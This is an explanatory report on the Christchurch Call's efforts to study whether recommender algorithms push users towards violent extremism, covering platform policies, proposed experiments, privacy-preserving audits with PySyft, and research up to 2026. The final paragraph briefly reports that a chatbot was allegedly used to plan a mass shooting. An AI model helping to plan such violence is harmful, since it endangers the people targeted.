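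Clegg also argued that Facebook had no financial reason to push people towards extremes, because advertisers don't want their brands next to hateful posts. As evidence, he cited a 2018 ranking change that favoured posts from friends and family over those from pages and cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. This does show that the company would sometimes accept people spending less time on its platform, but the advertising argument is weaker for borderline content, which may hold people's attention without being offensive enough to put advertisers off.

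Carmi (2021), in *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user*, replied that users cannot exercise the control Clegg described. They don't see most of the data that shape their feeds, and the settings are hard to follow and keep changing. In a British survey that Carmi worked on, half the participants liked personalised services, yet more than 90 per cent did not want companies to track their behaviour over time. Many evidently didn't realise that personalisation depends on this tracking. Carmi also dismissed Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button as incomplete and misleading.

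Clegg had conceded part of this when he wrote that users have "limited insight" into why a post appears. He promised better controls, including an easier way to switch to a chronological feed. That option turns ranking off, so Carmi's case is too strong if it means that users have no control. But a person who enjoys increasingly extreme material has little reason to switch.

The dinner comparison also leaves out the content that Facebook itself recommends. Clegg mentioned that Facebook had recently stopped recommending political groups to American users and was extending this worldwide. Until then, its software had been suggesting these groups as well as ranking posts from the sources people had chosen.

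### Secrecy and company control

After the summit, critics focused on how little outsiders could verify. Barnet and Agius, academics at Swinburne University in Melbourne, noted in the Lowy Institute's *Can violent extremist content online be eliminated?* that YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had all reported steps to stop their algorithms promoting extremist content, but wrote that the size of those steps was unclear "because their algorithms are secret". Just Security, which had also criticised the Call for leaving data collection aside, doubted how much of their "secret sauce" companies would share. The work plan's trade-secrets proviso gave that doubt some support.

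Barnet and Agius also objected that GIFCT's structure gave big technology companies too much power over what counts as extremist. Only those companies sat on its operating board, while governments and civil society had an advisory role. GIFCT stressed in its statement that it was now independent, with its own staff and executive director. Independent staff are some protection, but they still answered to a board of the companies whose conduct was at issue.

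The platforms don't seem to have replied directly to either article, but Clegg's March essay addresses some of the same issues. He agreed that private companies shouldn't make so many decisions about acceptable content alone, and said he would prefer democratic lawmakers to set the rules. He defended personalised advertising, which depends on the data collection that Just Security criticised, saying it keeps the service free.

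Shareholders had little more success than the critics. After the attack, the fund that invests for New Zealand's state pensions led a group of investors in pressing Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company, Alphabet. All three assured them that they were strengthening their controls, but none would let a board member meet the investors, according to NZ Super Fund (2021).

### From 2022 to 2026

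Microsoft and Twitter supported the Call's later work on algorithms, but Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were not taking part in October 2022 (RNZ, 2022). Microsoft's *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022) cited a published standard for responsible AI and a note on the limits of Personalizer, the company's personalisation software for business customers. A year later, in GZERO Media's *Christchurch Call had a global impact on tech giants*, Smith still described the industry's achievement mainly in terms of livestreams, recalling the aim that extremists should "never again" reach mass audiences during a massacre.

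Twitter then changed more than any other member. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff, including many who worked on safety. In 2023 he renamed it X, and the company ended the free data access that many academic studies had relied on. Critics had asked for more openness, and the company also published part of its recommendation code that year. The code alone reveals fairly little, because the ranking also depends on trained models and each user's records. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

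Meta moved in a similar direction. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow how public posts spread, and offered a replacement open to fewer people. In January 2025, days after Clegg announced his departure, it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It also said it would stop demoting most posts that software only predicted would break the rules, a category on its 2021 list. Its software would still look for terrorism and other serious violations.

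The effects are hard to measure from outside. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments tripled. The classifying software was about 79 per cent accurate, and American politics also became more violent in that period, so the policy may not account for the whole rise. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* describes a survey that also found more harmful content, and found that users were censoring themselves. The group behind it campaigns against the new rules. Both studies concern what people post, not what Meta's algorithms recommend.

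The companies have kept more of the measures they built for livestreams. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used mandatory notices to question Google, Meta and others about terrorist content (eSafety, 2025). Google and Meta reported that YouTube, Facebook Live and Instagram Live all had measures to detect it in live broadcasts.

Neither Meta nor X appears to have announced that it was leaving the Call. Staying requires little of them, because the Call sets no minimum for downranking or for researchers' access to data.

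## What did the algorithm work produce, and what does the evidence show?

Six months after the summit, Knott and colleagues explained why nobody outside the companies had established whether recommender algorithms lead people towards extremism. Researchers had tried several methods and got conflicting answers, partly because every method had a serious flaw.

*Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a follow-up report by Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), gives examples of studies and their limitations. In 2019 Ledwich and Zaitsev examined YouTube's recommendations across 800 political and cultural channels and found that they tended to lead away from extreme channels. But their data covered only recommendations to an anonymous viewer with no history, which leaves out personalisation. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues used software to follow recommended links, and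 it sometimes got from milder right-wing channels to more extreme ones, but real people don't click the way the software did. Recording volunteers' browsing is more realistic, but someone who is being radicalised is probably less likely to volunteer.

Most of these studies also couldn't separate cause from effect. If people who watch extremist videos get more of them recommended, the recommendations may have drawn them in, or their existing interest may have produced the recommendations. To tell these apart, someone has to change the algorithm for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, to find out which version keeps people on the platform. Knott and colleagues proposed that companies use the same tests to measure users' contact with TVEC and publish averages over large groups.

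### What to measure

An endpoint metric counts contact with TVEC itself, such as searches for it or views of a video before the company identified it as TVEC. A pathway metric covers material that might lead users to TVEC, such as borderline content.

Here is an invented example. A platform randomly assigns 200,000 users to two versions of its recommender algorithm and counts what they do over three months:

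| Invented figures | Current ranking | Alternative ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Searched for TVEC (endpoint) | 12 | 8 |
| Engaged with borderline content (pathway) | 3,000 | 2,400 |

The pathway difference is far too big to be luck, because chance would typically produce a gap of about 70 users and the gap here is 600. The endpoint difference could easily be luck, because with numbers this small, chance typically produces a gap of four or five. The platform would therefore know that the alternative ranking reduces contact with borderline content, but not whether it reduces contact with TVEC. Most people who watch a borderline video go no further. If one in 500 went on to seek out TVEC, 600 fewer viewers would mean about one fewer person doing so, which an experiment of this size could not detect.

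Knott and colleagues suggested using a survival model to check pathway metrics against the companies' logs. Medical researchers use these models to compare how long patients stay well under different treatments. The model would estimate how quickly people with different viewing habits begin to engage with TVEC. If viewers of one type of borderline content began much sooner than other users, that content would at least be a useful warning sign.

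Endpoint metrics are also less clear-cut than they look. Knott and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Frissen in which 36 per cent of young adults said they had searched for Islamic State beheading videos. Very few of them can have been turning to terrorism.

### The study Twitter offered to run

The New Zealand government invited one company to try this. Knott and colleagues did not name the company in 2021, but it was very probably Twitter, since their follow-up describes talks with Twitter that the government arranged. Twitter informally offered to run the study using a method it had already used on political content.

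When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random group of users on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues later compared what over 11 million of these users saw in 2020 with what more than 46 million users of the ranked feed saw. Ranking amplified every category of political content they examined, and users with the ranked feed were often more than twice as likely to see it. But in countries with enough far-left or far-right politicians to study, ranking generally amplified their tweets less than those of moderates.

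The algorithm did still amplify them, and an average over millions of people can hide a small group whose feeds became much more extreme. Politicians' tweets are also very different from TVEC. Still, Twitter ran a real experiment on its own platform, and it could have repeated the comparison for borderline content or TVEC if it had kept the relevant items in its logs.

Instead, Twitter wanted to tie the new study to privacy software it was developing with OpenMined, an open-source non-profit. Knott and colleagues wrote that those talks "didn't continue", and pointed out that the software was unnecessary because Huszár's team had managed without it. Twitter had not run the study by November 2022 and does not appear to have run it since.

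By the work plan's deadline in May 2022, its members had a detailed proposal but no data from any platform. In July 2022 a GIFCT working group proposed three pilots, including the one that Knott and colleagues wanted. Another would have used simulated users to test which behaviour prompts an algorithm to recommend TVEC-related material, and the third would have tracked how moderation affects recommendations. Companies and citizens' groups raised questions about privacy and consent. No company engineers belonged to the group, so it heard their technical objections second-hand. The group asked GIFCT to arrange meetings with individual companies, but by November Knott and colleagues knew of no planned meetings.

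The three proposals go some way towards the process members had promised to design. But they came two months late, and no company had committed to any of them.

This was the background to complaints about a "lack of traction" at the leaders' summit in September 2022, where one of the three sessions was on algorithms. According to RNZ (2022), InternetNZ said technology companies had a lot more to do to carry out their commitments. Leaders agreed to pursue "targeted research pilots", and Ardern announced the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes.

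### How the Initiative works

New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft backed the project, with OpenMined building the software. *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (Hearn, 2022) describes a plan for about nine months of work, first with synthetic and then with real data. According to OpenMined, Microsoft pledged $500,000 of the roughly US$1.5 million cost.

Twitter's part was to let trusted outsiders repeat the Huszár study. That would have been valuable because, as Twitter had acknowledged in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*, the totals it could safely publish limited other researchers' ability to replicate the findings. But after Elon Musk bought the company, he dismissed people from the team responsible. Luczak-Roesch (2022), in *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?*, thought the work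 was unlikely to happen. He seems to have been right about Twitter, but OpenMined found other platforms.

Its software, PySyft, lets an outside researcher get answers from data without seeing them:

1. The company loads the data onto a server that it controls, and gives the researcher mock data with the same structure.
2. The researcher uses the mock data to write and test code, then submits the code with an explanation of the question.
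3. The company reviews the request and approves or refuses it.
4. If the company approves, the code runs on the real data inside the company's server.
5. Only the result leaves, after the software has added some random noise to it.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that any given answer is almost equally likely whether or not one person's records are in the data. A number called epsilon limits the difference. With an epsilon of 0.1, one person's records can make an answer at most about 10 per cent more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Each further query reveals a little more. Ten queries at 0.1 add up to an epsilon of 1, at which one person's records can make a set of answers up to about 2.7 times as likely. The company therefore caps the total epsilon, called the privacy budget, and the software enforces the cap.

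This protection makes research on extremism harder because it obscures small counts. With an epsilon of 0.1, a standard method adds noise of about 10 to a count of users. That barely affects the count of 3,000 people in the invented example who engaged with borderline content, but it would make the count of 12 who searched for TVEC unreliable. Researchers could use more of the privacy budget on that one question, which would weaken privacy somewhat, or study much larger groups.

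### What the pilots found

The first phase ended in November 2023, nearly 14 months after the launch. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, reports that four outside researchers sent queries to the French video site Dailymotion and Microsoft's LinkedIn. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, also mention a collaboration with Twitter, but neither account reports a finding from it.

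The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's recommender algorithm favoured suggestive videos. The data linked each video's title and tags to a measure of how heavily the algorithm recommended it. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

For LinkedIn, the researchers studied how the algorithm distributed job postings across industries. According to OpenDP, the project behind the privacy software that LinkedIn required, they had about 70 million rows of data, each recording the post at the top of a user's feed in one session. The data did not include posts further down the feed.

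The researchers also found that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10 per cent of videos received 75 per cent of recommendations, according to OpenMined's summary, *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. The average video in that top tenth therefore got 27 times as many recommendations as the average video in the rest. Whether this is harmful depends on what the popular videos are, since a site that recommended football highlights to everyone would produce a similar figure.

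The pilots showed that access can work. Outsiders used two companies' private records to answer their own questions, without the long legal negotiations that such research usually requires. That was an advance on 2021, when companies could cite privacy and trade secrets as obstacles.

The results provide no evidence about radicalisation. None of the reported questions concerned extremist content, and the researchers analysed logs of what the algorithms had already recommended rather than testing different versions on random groups of users. By the standard Knott and colleagues had set, this method would have shown only a correlation even if the researchers had asked about extremism.

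Companies also kept a good deal of control. They could refuse any query, and the researchers had to trust that the data on the server were complete. Beers and Toner say future versions could include checks against a company deleting records or substituting a different system. They also want legislation to compel companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

The algorithm work did not include the platforms that mattered most. The Spinoff noted that Google, Meta and TikTok had all stayed out. RNZ (2023) reported that Google and Meta also sent no one to the Call's summit in November 2023, which Macron took to mean that "they don't want to play anymore". A clean result from Dailymotion is very little evidence about YouTube or Facebook, the platforms at issue in the Christchurch case.

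European law may eventually get further with the large platforms. The Digital Services Act requires them to have independent audits every year, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for their private data. But *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the published audit reports and found that auditors used inconsistent approaches and lacked methods that could assess complex algorithmic behaviour.

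### Research since 2025

Earlier research had already cast doubt on the simplest account, that an algorithm turns ordinary viewers into extremists. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (2021) found that YouTube amplified extreme and fringe material when researchers interacted with far-right content, but that Reddit and Gab did not. In 2023 Chen and colleagues published browsing records from 1,181 Americans. Viewing of extremist YouTube channels was concentrated among a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

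Academics have since run experiments without the companies' help. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that resembled YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they gave some participants balanced recommendations and others politically slanted ones. The slant had limited effects on participants' policy opinions. This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on the average viewer, but much weaker evidence about the effect of months of viewing, because the exposure was short.

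Two experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people more or less material hostile to the other party and to democratic norms changed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The change was small, but the researchers altered only the order of posts, so they could attribute it to ranking.

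Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If so, a study that only turns the algorithm off can miss changes the algorithm has already made to what people see.

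None of the three experiments measured support for violence or engagement with TVEC, and becoming more conservative is not radicalisation in the Call's sense. The experiments' results are also averages, whereas terrorism involves very few people. If an algorithm radicalised one user in 10,000, an experiment with 9,000 participants would probably include at most one such person, who would barely change the average.

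Studies with automated accounts come closer to examining extremist material, but they measure what a platform shows rather than what people come to believe. *Amplifying Antisemitism* reports that TikTok's algorithm can quickly expose minors to antisemitic content. It also found more overt antisemitism on Rumble, where analysts collected 4,412 videos from a list called "Editor's Picks" and reviewed 259 that keywords had flagged. The name suggests that staff choose the videos, in which case personalisation would not explain the antisemitism found there.

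Such results may not last, either. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier studies that had used fake accounts. Changes to the platform and its content, along with shortcomings in the original papers, made this difficult, and the findings often held only in the short term. A failure to reproduce a result doesn't mean the original was wrong, since the algorithm may have changed, but it does mean that an audit from 2022 is a poor guide to what TikTok recommends in 2026.

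Ranking clearly affects what people see, and it can modestly shift some political attitudes. We still don't know whether it moves a small number of vulnerable people towards terrorism. The experiment that Knott and colleagues proposed in 2021 would be one of the better ways to find out, because a large platform could include enough users for researchers to detect rare behaviour.

### The Christchurch Call Foundation

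The foundation that took over coordination of the Call in May 2024 launched with Ardern as patron and funding pledges from members and philanthropic donors, according to Scoop. It inherited the algorithm work. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still describes the Initiative's purpose as understanding the role of algorithms in radicalisation and developing interventions, but the achievement it describes is the first phase. No later pilot on extremist content appears to have produced published results. OpenMined has meanwhile used its software elsewhere, including in a trial evaluation of an AI model with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute.

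The Foundation has also studied chatbots. Its 2026 Elevate benchmark tested how 11 of them respond when users explore extremist ideas or express grievances. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain the concern behind the Foundation's work with Digital Public Square on such a benchmark. They cite the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan. Chatbots are easier to test from outside than recommender algorithms, because a tester can write the messages and read the replies without access to anyone's private records. But testing replies covers only part of what went wrong in the Tumbler Ridge case. According to Windeler and Rice, OpenAI did not contact the local police, despite recommendations from its own safety team.
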